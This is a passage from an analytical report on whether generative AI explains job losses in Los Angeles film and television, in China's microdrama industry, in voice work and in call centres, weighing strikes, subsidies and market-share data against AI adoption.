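### Streaming, strikes, mergers and cheaper locations

Otis College blames much of the fall on the end of the streaming boom. Streaming companies competed for subscribers by commissioning new series until subscriptions no longer covered the cost, then cut their budgets. According to the county report, 260 streaming series were made in the United States in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025. Axios adds that companies across the information sector hired too many people after the pandemic and have since cut back.

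Los Angeles's share of those series also fell, from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. That works out at about 90 series in 2019 and 98 in 2025, when its old share would have given it 143. Production of cinema films in the county fell by 52 per cent over the same period, and the county report attributes more than three-quarters of that fall to lost market share. When a film moves to another state or country, a crew there does the work, so the local jobs lost were not lost to AI tools.

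Other places attract productions with subsidies, which Beacon Economics' *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) lists by state, country and city. No single rival has gained most of the work. Taner Osman, who co-wrote the Otis College studies, told LAist that Los Angeles had not lost its share to Atlanta. California has expanded its tax credit. Productions that received it made up 40 per cent of scripted location shooting in the third quarter of 2026, twice the share a year earlier, but total filming still fell. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*, traced the second-quarter fall to reality shows that left the city, while television dramas held on. Reality shows use few visual effects, so better effects software is unlikely to be why they left.

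American screenwriters went on strike from May to September 2023 and actors from July to November, which stopped most scripted production. Both unions wanted limits on AI, but the work stopped because of the strikes, not because AI had taken it over. LAist reports that Los Angeles County had 35 per cent of the country's film and television jobs at the start of 2023 and 27 per cent at the end.

Mergers eliminate jobs because the combined company needs only one of each department. KESQ's *4,500 LA film, TV jobs at risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. merger* (2026) takes its figure from a county report and spreads the losses over three years. Hall cites a lower estimate of 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles, many of them in corporate and technology departments. These losses are forecasts, so they cannot explain the fall up to 2025. They will arrive just as studios use AI more, which will make the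 effects of mergers and AI harder to tell apart.

Several of these causes hit Technicolor at once. The French group owned MPC and The Mill, two of the best-known effects companies, and employed thousands of people, many in India. It ran out of money in February 2025 and closed most of its studios. Its chief executive, Caroline Parot, told staff that it had failed to find new investors. She blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, the cost of splitting from its former parent company and a drop in orders after the writers' strike. She did not name AI as a cause, though she was not a neutral judge of why her company failed. The films MPC was working on still needed their effects, so other companies took over some of the shots. AI reduced employment in this case only to the extent that it allowed those companies to use fewer artists than MPC would have.

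### Why most of the loss came too early

California's creative industries as a whole lost 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. In an update, Otis College (2026) also reported losses of 22,300 jobs in the latest year and 0.9 per cent in the year before. If both years run from one third quarter to the next, the state had about 763,000 creative jobs in the autumn of 2023, and about 85,000 of the 114,000 losses had happened by then, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Writers and actors were on strike at the time, and video generators could make only short, crude clips.

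Film, television and sound accounted for 60 per cent of the losses in the latest year, or about 13,400 jobs. That is less than a quarter of the 59,000 that the sector had lost since 2022. Netflix first disclosed generated footage in one of its series in 2025, so video tools could plausibly have caused only some of those 13,400 losses and very few of the earlier ones. Concept artists are a likely exception, because image generators could already compete with them in 2023. Studios may also have hired less because they expected better tools.

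Comparing jobs with output supports the same conclusion. If tools were doing the crews' work, employment would fall faster than production, because each production would need fewer people. In Los Angeles County, payroll jobs fell by 36 per cent from their 2022 peak, while location shooting fell by 46 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the shooting figure leaves out soundstages and post-production, and studios keep office staff when filming stops. AI may also reduce both numbers, as when an editor uses it to repair a shot and saves a day of reshooting. Still, there is no sign in these figures that productions had begun to manage with much smaller crews.

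### Shift-share analysis, step by step

Otis College used a method called shift-share analysis to separate what happened in California from what happened everywhere. The method splits the change in an industry's jobs in one state into three parts. Let E be the number of jobs at the start, g the growth rate of all jobs in the country, i the growth rate of the industry across the country, and s the growth rate of the industry in the state. Then:

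change in jobs = E × g + E × (i − g) + E × (s − i)

Suppose a state starts with 100,000 film jobs. Over three years, total American employment grows by 3 per cent, while film employment falls by 20 per cent nationally and by 30 per cent in the state.

- **National growth:** if film jobs in the state had grown as fast as all American jobs, the state would have gained 3,000.
- **Industry mix:** film did 23 percentage points worse than the whole economy, which accounts for a loss of 23,000.
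- **Regional shift:** film in the state did 10 points worse than film in the country, which accounts for a loss of 10,000.

The parts add up to the 30,000 jobs the state lost. California's creative industries lost 114,000 jobs from late 2022 to 2025. Otis College attributed about half of these, or 57,000, to the regional shift and the other half to nationwide industry trends.

The method shows where jobs disappeared but not why. Suppose AI had removed 5 per cent of the original film jobs in every state. Without AI, film employment would have fallen by 15 per cent across the country and by 25 per cent in the state. The industry part of the state's loss would have been 18,000 jobs instead of 23,000, and the regional part would still have been 10,000. The method therefore counts all 5,000 jobs lost to AI in the industry part, where it cannot separate them from jobs lost to the end of the streaming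 boom. A large regional part is evidence against AI as the cause of that part of the loss, but not of the rest.

AI would add to California's extra job losses if companies there adopted it faster than companies elsewhere. Otis College tested this by comparing each creative sector's exposure to AI with its performance in California relative to the rest of the country. If AI explained the extra losses, the most exposed sectors should have done worst, but the least exposed sectors did. This is useful evidence against unusually fast AI job losses in California. However, the test compares only nine sectors, and it cannot detect losses that AI caused at the same rate in every state.

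Otis College's sector figures do not add up to its total of 57,000 jobs lost to conditions particular to California. The four largest losses it attributes to those conditions were 4,500 jobs in creative goods, 4,500 among independent artists and their managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. The other five sectors must each have lost 4,000 or fewer, so the total cannot exceed 37,100. The college may have calculated the 57,000 by treating the creative economy as a single industry. In that case, part of the "California-specific" loss would reflect the state's unusually large number of film jobs at a bad time for film everywhere.

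If the sector figures are right, regional factors account for at most 4,000 of the roughly 59,000 jobs lost in film. The industry part, which is the part that could include any effect of AI, would then account for more than nine-tenths of the fall. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Los Angeles lost market share, unless most of the work moved abroad or to other parts of California. The shift-share figures therefore do little to rule out AI as a cause in film, and the argument that AI was not the cause depends mainly on timing and on the known effects of strikes and budget cuts.

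### The growth of exposed occupations

In its other main test, Otis College looked at occupations instead of industries. It tracked employment from 2022 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI under each of three published measures. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could largely automate. The Pew Research Center (2023) looked at how many of an occupation's work activities are highly exposed, and Felten and colleagues (2021) compared what AI can do with the abilities that the work requires.

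Occupations highly exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of the economy. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who have low exposure scores, lost them. Since 2019, employers have advertised two to three times as many vacancies in highly exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, and that gap has not narrowed. The opposite pattern would be more likely if AI were destroying creative jobs on a large scale.

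The result is weaker evidence about film than about creative work in general, partly because the exposed occupations include software developers. New media, which includes much of California's technology industry, has 25 per cent of the state's creative jobs, compared with 19 per cent for film, television and sound. Suppose 70 of every 100 people in exposed occupations write software and 30 work in film. If software jobs grow by 10 per cent and film jobs shrink by 20 per cent, the group still grows slightly, from 100 people to 101.

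The scores may also not account for the tools that matter most in film. Eloundou and colleagues built theirs for language models, and Felten and colleagues published theirs before video generators existed. In Makridis, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the language-model measure gives music directors and composers a score of about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and actors 0.18. Video generators can replace extras in crowd scenes, which language models cannot do, so 0.18 probably understates the risk for background actors. The single score for special effects artists and animators also covers both specialists whose tasks the tools do well and specialists whose tasks they do badly.

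Otis College's chart of exposed occupations is labelled as covering California, but the methods section describes national survey data. If the data are national, the chart cannot show how exposed workers in Hollywood fared. The college's yearly update also says that the number of creative professionals in California rose by 2.1 per cent in 2025 while support staff lost jobs. The 2.1 per cent figure is a forecast that blends a statistical trend, recent momentum and national survey results, so it is weaker evidence against AI as the cause than a head count would be. It also includes designers and photographers who work outside the creative industries.

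### What studies of artists' jobs and pay found

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artists with each other rather than with other workers. It uses the language-model scores to rank artistic occupations by their exposure to generative AI, then follows their jobs and earnings from 2017 to 2024. The method assumes that without generative AI, jobs and earnings in the more and less exposed occupations would have followed parallel trends, so it attributes any divergence after ChatGPT's release to generative AI.

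He found no clear fall in earnings, with estimates near zero and sometimes slightly positive. The effect on employment was less certain, because some versions of the analysis showed weaker job growth in 2023 for the more exposed artists and others did not. Discussing the published version, Makridis (2026) says in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that early harm would probably appear in employment, because employers can change staffing and contracts before they change pay.

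Makridis describes the evidence on employment as mixed, which is the safest summary, but others have summarised his research in opposite ways. *Post-ChatGPT*, a summary from the W. P. Carey School of Business at his university, is subtitled "Jobs stayed, tasks changed". Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, cite the same research as evidence of job reductions among the most exposed artists.

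His clearest finding is that artists in exposed occupations worked more hours, which he thinks may come from extra experiments and revisions. But the rise began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so something else must have started it. He would also miss any effect common to all artists, because he measures only the gap between more and less exposed ones. One advantage of his survey data for studying film is that they include self-employed people, whom payroll records omit.

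Palmedo and colleagues found that employment in film and sound recording, publishing and broadcasting fell by 6.0 per cent on average between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, while it rose by 3.9 per cent in other industries. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before then. The researchers also compared city regions by the number of vacancies that listed AI skills. In film and sound recording, a rise in these vacancies was associated with lower employment among people without education beyond high school, and the link became stronger after late 2022. It existed before generative AI, however, so the tools cannot be its only cause. Palmedo and colleagues say they have not shown that AI was responsible for the job losses.

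Pay can fall even when the number of jobs does not. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) covered all American occupations and compared those at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI with those at the 10th. Wages were 4.9 per cent lower in the more exposed occupations and starting wages were 10.76 per cent lower, with no detectable change in employment. If the same happened in film, a new effects artist could lose income to AI without any effect on the employment figures. Makridis found something different for artists, but he studied a narrower group over a period that ended in 2024.

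American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year, according to figures from the data journalist Joseph Politano reported in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). Politano compared the length and depth of the decline with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but did not try to explain it. Despite the article's headline, the data show only that the losses followed ChatGPT's release. Graphic design, publishing, broadcasting and film lost the most jobs, while museums and the performing arts grew. AI could have caused this pattern, because it cannot put on live performances, but so could the return of live audiences after the pandemic, together with the move of advertising and viewers to social media.

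### The forecast of 118,500 affected jobs

The Animation Guild's *Future Unscripted* (2024) includes a forecast that can seem to have come true. CVL Economics, the consultancy that later worked on the Los Angeles County report, surveyed 300 entertainment executives in late 2023 and estimated that generative AI would affect 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026. Employment in film and sound recording is now about 120,000 jobs below its peak.

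CVL's forecast of 118,500 affected jobs includes any job in which AI would change many of the tasks, whether or not the job disappeared. An assistant editor who now checks automatic transcripts instead of typing them is still employed, but their job counts as affected. If each of the 118,500 jobs lost a quarter of its hours and employers cut staff in proportion, about 29,600 full-time jobs would be lost. No official statistic counts affected jobs, so nobody can check the forecast directly against employment data.

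The dates do not match either. The loss of 120,000 jobs is measured from the 2022 peak, but the executives made their forecast in late 2023, after strikes had stopped production for months. Some of those jobs were lost before the forecast. The industries also differ, because the official category includes recorded music and cinemas but leaves out many television jobs, which are counted under broadcasting.

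The survey measured what executives expected to do with a technology that few of them had used on a finished film. They may have overestimated the technology or understated the cuts they planned. The Animation Guild, a union for animation workers, also had an interest in drawing attention to the threat. The forecast could still be roughly right about changes to tasks, even if AI caused only a small part of the job losses.

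### Data that would separate AI from the other causes

Each possible cause of the fall in jobs would have a different effect on figures that studios and effects companies could supply. The table shows the effect each cause would have if it acted alone.

| Cause | Films and series made | Artist hours per comparable shot | Roto jobs compared with lighting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | Fewer in most places | Little change | Both fall |
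| Strikes | Fewer in 2023, then a recovery | Little change | Both fall, then recover |
| Production moves abroad | Fewer in California, more elsewhere | Little change | Both fall in California and rise elsewhere |
| Mergers | Somewhat fewer | Little change | Little difference, and office jobs fall most |
| AI tools | The same or more | Fewer | Roto falls much further |

Hours per shot would be the most useful measure. Effects companies need to know how long shots take in order to bid for work, and many log artists' time. A researcher could compare equally difficult shots from before and after a company adopted a tool. Otherwise, a company that moved on to harder shots could seem to have saved no time.

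Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare work for clients who forbid generative tools with work for clients who allow them. The same company may make similar shots for both in the same month. The streaming slump and exchange rates would affect both kinds of work, so a difference in hours would suggest that the tools were the cause. Clients who ban AI may also be fussier about quality, so a fair comparison would have to account for how often each client asked for changes.

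Researchers would also need records of freelance contracts, including their length and pay. An effects company that replaces ten six-month contracts with ten three-month ones halves the work but hires the same number of people. Researchers would need the same records from Canada, Britain and India to tell whether jobs lost in Los Angeles disappeared or moved abroad.

Netflix could answer part of the question for its own titles by publishing the paid hours by trade for *The American Experiment* and for a similar documentary made without the tools. Researchers could then see whose work the reported savings came from.

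## Where have AI video and synthetic voices already replaced people?

In Los Angeles, film jobs fell along with the amount of filming, so the figures there show little sign of AI replacing workers. In China's short-drama industry, film sets emptied in 2026 while the number of new titles rose sharply, as one would expect if software were replacing casts and crews. Short dramas are therefore the strongest evidence so far that generative video has displaced film workers.

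Short dramas, or microdramas, are serials made for phones. An episode lasts about 90 seconds, and a whole serial can be as long as a feature film. McCarthy and Jiang, in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*, describe live-action crews who shot an entire serial in roughly a week, working 18 to 20 hours a day. Many of them worked in Hengdian, a town in eastern China with a vast complex of film sets. To make an AI drama, a small team shortens a script or novel, chooses the look of the characters and sets, and draws up a storyboard. Workers known as "card-pullers" then generate each clip repeatedly until one version suits the scene.

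### What the figure of 95 per cent counts

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that 95 per cent of the 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter were made with AI. The figure comes from the China Netcasting Services Association, a trade body, according to Gizmodo's *As That Whole ‘Tilly Norwood’ Thing Peters Out*. Xinmin Weekly's *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026) ("AI has invaded short dramas. Is Hengdian ready?") gives the association's count as about 122,000 AI titles. That count includes only titles made without cameras or live actors, according to *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026*.

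gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026) takes the figure to mean "near-total displacement", but a share of titles is not a share of jobs. About 6,000 of the quarter's titles were not wholly AI-made. China's broadcasting regulator counted 33,000 short dramas in the whole of 2025, as Chen (2026) reports in *China’s top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*, or about 8,250 a quarter. On those numbers, live-action releases fell by roughly 27 per cent while total releases rose more than fifteenfold.

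The comparison is rough, because the two counts may define a title differently. Xinmin Weekly reports that a single app, Hongguo, was adding 200 to 300 titles a day during the boom, or at least 73,000 a year at that rate. The first quarter also began before the change, since ByteDance, which owns Hongguo and the video app Douyin, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February. By spring, an executive in Xi'an estimated that live-action production had fallen by 70 to 80 per cent, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). That estimate, like the other Caixin figures here, comes from an AI-generated digest published with the magazine's article, so it needs some caution.

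AI titles had a much smaller share of the audience than of the releases, at least at first. They drew nearly 30 per cent of short-drama views during the Spring Festival holiday in February, according to DataEye research figures reproduced by GMT8 Press. Barmack writes in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?* that AI "digital humans" rose from 7 to 38 per cent of China's top titles in a year, but GMT8 Press shows that the chart behind those figures covers only animated dramas, which never needed actors on camera. In May, 89 of the top 100 titles in the animation category were AI-made.

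Producers have since begun using the software to imitate live action. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that by June more than 70 per cent of AI titles simulated real people.

### Fewer days on set, for less pay

*2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (a report on the structure of China's micro-drama industry and its employment in 2025), by 张, 蒋 and colleagues at Peking University (2026), estimates that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people just before the change: 450,000 crew, writers and post-production staff, 32,000 principal actors and 207,000 extras. No official statistics cover this workforce, so the team based its estimate on fieldwork, interviews and a model. It also estimated that these people worked 36.85 million days in total, an average of 53 days each, which is equivalent to roughly 147,000 full-time jobs at 250 days a year.

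Actors' working days fell quickly. An actor whom McCarthy and Jiang call Junlin worked 25 days a month in the spring of 2026 and seven days in June. According to Barmack, another actor, Zhang Xiaolei, who had appeared in about 200 short dramas in two years, told Chinese media that he had had one booking so far in 2026. Xinmin Weekly's reporter, 王, visited Hengdian that summer and found fewer crews than a year earlier, or even three years earlier, when the boom was starting.

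Some of this work went directly to AI. Xinmin Weekly reports that the actor Xu Peng was expecting two roles after the New Year holiday, but the production company laid off staff, cut more than half its live-action projects and had several of the scripts made with AI instead. Crews lost work too. A photographer told The Standard (*Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*) that he had got one job in March and earned less than 5,000 yuan (about $750).

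Pay also fell. By July leading actors were earning less than half of their previous pay, mid-tier actors' pay had fallen by more than 80 per cent on average, and extras were earning less than 100 yuan a day. The state broadcaster CCTV published these figures, which Chen (2026) cites in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*.

Part of this decline was the end of a boom. Xinmin Weekly found leads earning 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day in late 2023, and one production paying 70,000 in 2025. A top lead who lost half of a 2025 fee could still earn far more than leads did in 2023, but mid-level actors now earn less than they did then. The Peking University team put second leads at 1,500 to 2,500 yuan a day in 2025, and an 80 per cent cut leaves 300 to 500, compared with 500 to 1,500 in 2023. Someone who took that cut and lost as many days as Junlin would earn about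 6 per cent of their former monthly income.

Extras were already earning only 80 to 150 yuan a day, so their rate had little room to fall. They have mainly lost days of work.

### Whether cheaper dramas created enough new work

Estimates of the saving vary widely. One studio told McCarthy and Jiang that a five-person team could make a 120-minute drama of ordinary quality in about a week for 15,000 yuan, less than a tenth of the cost of a cheap live shoot. The Wuhan company Manghe reported cutting costs to a third of those for live action, and another firm's costs fell from 300,000 yuan to 50,000, according to Sixth Tone.

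The number of titles grew because they became cheap to make. DataEye counted 220,000 new AI dramas on Douyin alone in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 a day nationwide, or some 290,000 in the half-year. These counts don't show whether the extra titles created enough work to make up for the labour saved on each one.

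A rough calculation suggests that work on AI dramas did not make up for the work lost on live-action shoots. The Peking University team counted more than 3,000 live-action titles a month and 36.85 million workdays in 2025, or about 1,000 workdays per title. An AI drama made by five people in seven days takes 35. At that rate, 220,000 AI dramas need 7.7 million workdays. Live-action work averaged 18.4 million workdays per half-year in 2025, and if shoots fell by 75 per cent, 4.6 million of those remain. The total is 12.3 million, a third less than before. With the government's higher count of titles, the loss is a fifth. If one person makes each AI drama in a week, it is two thirds. Caixin describes animated-drama teams that shrank from six people to one within three months, so two thirds may be closer to the truth.

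The new work also goes to different people. According to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026), some former animators, camera operators and effects artists now help to build AI drama systems. But AI dramas don't need make-up artists or extras. The work is also no longer well paid. Tan Chen, a student who runs an AI studio, told McCarthy and Jiang that clients first paid him 1,000 yuan per finished minute and now offer as little as 150. At that lower rate, a 120-minute drama brings in 18,000 yuan, only slightly above the 15,000 that another studio gave as its cost.

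Viewers cannot absorb fifteen times as many dramas. Users of short-drama apps already watched for two hours a day in August 2025, according to the Peking University team. Revenue forecasts for 2026 range from 120 billion yuan, cited in *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026*, to the 200 billion that the Peking University team thought possible. The industry took in about 100 billion in 2025, so even the highest forecast would only double revenue. Zhu Zhili, who develops AI dramas, told ChinaTechNews that about 1,000 of the half-year's 220,000 titles had succeeded, or under 0.5%. Many producers of the others may stop when they run out of money. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes insiders who expect nearly all inexperienced entrants to lose money.

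### The subsidy that ended in the same month

Funding for live-action dramas changed in February 2026, as did AI. ByteDance had been paying producers of these dramas a guaranteed sum per title, but late that month Hongguo cancelled the guarantees for mid-tier producers. A vice-president of Douyin said the company was adjusting the scheme and would keep investing in live action. *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026) quotes the actor Yin Jiaxuan, who blames platform policy and falling investment as well as AI.

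According to Caixin, ByteDance spent 2.5 billion yuan on the subsidy in 2025, at 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title, which was most of a typical budget. If all the money went on guarantees, it supported roughly 7,000 to 12,500 titles, or about a fifth to two fifths of the regulator's count for that year. Ending the subsidy could therefore explain a large part of the fall in live shoots, but is unlikely to explain a fall of 70 to 80 per cent on its own. Hongguo has since brought back some support, and shooting has picked up only slightly, mostly for expensive productions and very cheap ones.

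ByteDance was under pressure to raise profits and had reason to cut the scheme anyway, but its own video generator made the decision easier because it could fill the app with cheap dramas.

### Courts protect employees better than actors

Disputes over jobs lost to AI are rising in China, according to gen-ai.news and Wang's *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (2026), though neither gives a number. Wang describes the case of Zhou, a quality supervisor whose employer, a Hangzhou financial technology firm, dismissed him when he refused a new post that cut his monthly salary from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. Arbitrators and courts ruled in his favour. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that judges in Guangzhou found a technology company had illegally dismissed a graphic designer whose work AI had taken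 over. The company had argued that "major changes in objective circumstances" justified dismissing him. In a similar case, arbitrators reasoned that an employer cannot pass the risks of new technology on to its staff, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

These rulings help people who have an employer. Short-drama actors and crews move from one project to the next, so an actor who isn't hired again has no employer to accuse of unfair dismissal. Performers have instead sued over the use of their faces. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* that Zhao has sued Hongguo's operator over characters that resemble her. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which using an identifiable person's likeness without permission counts as infringement. Such a case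 can win compensation for the use of a face, but it does not restore lost work.

### How software replaces a voice

A speech model is trained on recordings of many speakers to learn how written words sound. To clone a voice, the software reduces a short sample to a set of numbers that capture its pitch, tone and accent, and the model uses them to read out any text in that voice. Alternatively, a performer acts the line, and the software changes the voice but keeps the timing and emotion. This method still needs a performer, but one person can play every part.

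AI dubbing software transcribes the original dialogue, translates it, generates the new lines in a copy of the actor's voice, and adjusts their length. A video model then redraws the actor's mouth in each frame to match the new words. In ordinary dubbing, an adapter rewrites the translation to fit the mouth movements, and a director, a sound engineer and a cast of voice actors record it. Lip-sync software changes the picture to fit the words, so the adapter's work is no longer necessary either.

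The saving from cloned voices grows with the number of languages. Dubbing a drama with eight speaking parts into five languages takes 40 performances. With cloned voices it takes none, although someone fluent should check each version.

How much labour remains depends on how much checking the generated audio needs. Suppose a narrator spends 20 hours in a studio to produce a ten-hour audiobook. Listening to the generated version once takes ten hours, which is half the time saved. A ten-second voice-over for an advert takes seconds to check, and an advertiser can generate 50 versions and keep one. Video games need thousands of short lines, and if the software creates them during play, nobody can check them in advance. By this reasoning, advertising voices are the easiest to replace, and narrators keep some work as long as publishers insist on careful checking.

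AI tools have taken over some of the jobs that the Peking University team expected exports of Chinese dramas to create. In early 2026 the team listed translation and multilingual dubbing among the new jobs that exports were creating, and noted that foreign actors were coming to China to shoot dramas in English. By July, China Securities Journal was describing producers who had gone beyond subtitles, face swaps and lip-sync and were also replacing the characters' appearance and the cultural setting. Hao Cheng, of the streaming company Mango TV, told the paper that this used to require an entirely separate local team. Exports grew over the same period, with spending on TikTok adverts for the dramas in North America more than ten times as high in May as at the start of the year.

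None of this measures how much voice performers have lost, and the university's job estimate does not list them separately. Software supplied the voices in the 122,000 AI dramas of the first quarter, but most of those dramas would not have been made if producers had needed to pay a cast. The clearer loss is the work on live-action dramas that were never shot, because Hengdian and Xi'an both had businesses that dubbed such dramas.

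### Adverts and invented actors

China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that AI performers are moving from short dramas into advertising. Adverts suit the tools for the same reasons short dramas do, and they are even shorter. Li Xiaolong, a young actor and drama student, told the newspaper that producers can change an expression or movement by rewriting the instructions, so they need fewer reshoots. He also finds it hard to get day jobs that once paid more than 1,000 yuan. This is one actor's account, and China Daily doesn't report how many commercials are made without a shoot.

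The AI-generated performers who get this work are mostly anonymous. Gizmodo contrasts them with Tilly Norwood, an AI actress whose creator hoped producers would want her as a star. That plan has faded, while Chinese producers have made large numbers of phone videos with unknown AI faces. Some of these faces are based on real people. A children's television presenter told the Financial Times that she felt forced to let a company record her for digital use. Barmack reports that a licensed face can cost as little as $15 an episode.

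### How far short dramas predict what happens to films

Several features of short dramas made replacement easy. Producers release huge numbers of titles in the hope that one becomes a hit, so a bad one costs them little. Small screens hide flaws, and clips last only seconds. Many viewers are over 40 and live in smaller cities, and Caixin's sources say they care mainly about the emotional pull of the plot. Crews had no lasting contracts that could have slowed the change. ByteDance owned the video generator, two of the main apps and a large library of novels to adapt, so it did not have to persuade other companies to accept AI dramas.

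Feature films differ on most of these points. 杨 (2026) writes in *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款* ("An AI feature could be a hit this autumn"), an interview with Gong Yu, chief executive of the streaming company iQiyi, that Chinese films often cost 60 or 70 million yuan or more and that their opening day can decide their fate. With so much money in one film, a studio has more to lose if a character's face changes between shots. American studios also have to deal with unions. Gong nevertheless expects AI to cut the cost of screen content to a tenth or a twentieth of its current level and to multiply the number of titles, though his company has an interest in that forecast because it would distribute them. China's film regulator has licensed a first AI-generated feature for cinemas, a 90-minute science-fiction film that it classed as animation.

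Live-action short dramas have survived in China at the highest and lowest budgets. Xinmin Weekly reports that AI replaced mid-budget productions first, and that dramas with real actors still rank in Hongguo's top ten. If film and television follow the same path, modestly budgeted series and genre films are at greater risk than blockbusters or very cheap shoots. The change may be slower, because a short drama takes about a week to produce and a feature takes a year or more. The Chinese switch took a few months.

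Short dramas can also take work from film crews, even if nobody uses AI to generate a film, by drawing viewers away from series made with full crews. AI has made these phone serials much cheaper to supply, and in China they already earn nearly twice as much as the cinema box office.

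## What happens in a call centre when AI takes part of the calls?

Few call centres have replaced all their human agents with AI, whereas Chinese producers could do without a film shoot because a generated drama needs nobody on set. Most call centres use AI either to help human agents (agent assist) or to hold the conversation itself (automated agents). Agent assist mostly makes the work easier for beginners, while automated agents take many of the simple contacts and leave the rest to people.

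### Agent assist

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents who worked for a large American company that sells business software. Most were based in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 showed them suggested replies and links to the company's own documents. The agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 per cent of them.

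The software supplier had only two trainers and the company had a limited budget, so agents in the same team got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between agents and of events that affect everyone, such as the tax season. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the result if they picked people who were about to improve. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date the tool first reached each agent's team, and the gain was at least as large.

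Agents with the AI tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 per cent, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour within two months, a rate colleagues without it took eight to ten months to reach. Some of the gain came from learning, since agents who had used the tool for a few months still worked faster during software crashes than they had before they got it, though crashes were rare and the estimate is noisy.

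If output per hour rises by 15 per cent, the same chats need 13 per cent fewer agent hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or total hiring, so they could not tell whether the company employed fewer people as a result. They found that newer agents with the tool quit less often, so an employer has fewer vacancies to leave unfilled. But if a beginner can match a veteran within two months, as they also found, the employer has less reason to pay for experience. Veterans contributed to this, because the supplier gave extra weight to the best agents' chats when it trained the model.

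*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar assistant, given to randomly chosen chat agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Those agents finished chats sooner and customers rated them higher, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. The best-rated fifth of agents got lower ratings and more repeat contacts with the tool. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best-rated ones spent longer away from each customer when they used it.

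### How an automated agent handles a call

Newer telephone systems link speech recognition, a large language model and speech synthesis, instead of using the older menus of key presses, as *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) explains. When the software detects that the caller has stopped speaking, speech recognition turns the sound into text. The language model receives that text along with the conversation so far, the company's instructions and a list of actions it may request. If the caller asks about a late parcel, the model requests the order record, another program fetches it from the company's database, and the model writes a reply. A synthetic voice then reads the reply. Some recent models skip the text stage and work directly from sound to sound.

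The software usually hands a call to a person when the caller asks for one, fails the identity check, wants something the software isn't permitted to do, or repeats the same request without success. Some companies also run a separate program that checks for signs of anger. In a well-designed handover, the agent receives a transcript so the caller doesn't have to start again.

In some calls the law fixes the order of the conversation. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built a Thai debt-collection agent that must confirm it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt. If the debtor's mother picks up, even a friendly and fluent explanation of the loan breaks the rules. Every creditor writes its own version of the procedure and keeps revising it, so the team trained the model on 2,506 conversations that followed 297 different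 procedures. They also audited the specification and found 11 defects in it, so some of an automated agent's mistakes come from the people who wrote its instructions.

Companies can also build these systems from recordings of their own agents' calls. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to do this for routine sales calls and recommends leaving complex ones to people.

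People do not necessarily prefer to talk to the agent that sounds more human. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), 654 American listeners heard pairs of agents speak the same line. Some were asked which agent sounded more like a real person and others which they would rather talk to, and their answers diverged.

### What a containment rate leaves out

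The containment rate, the share of calls that end without a human agent, can include callers who gave up or will ring again. If 400 of 1,000 calls end this way, the rate is 40 per cent. But if 80 of those callers hung up in frustration and another 60 ring back the next day, the system has solved only 260 problems, or 26 per cent.

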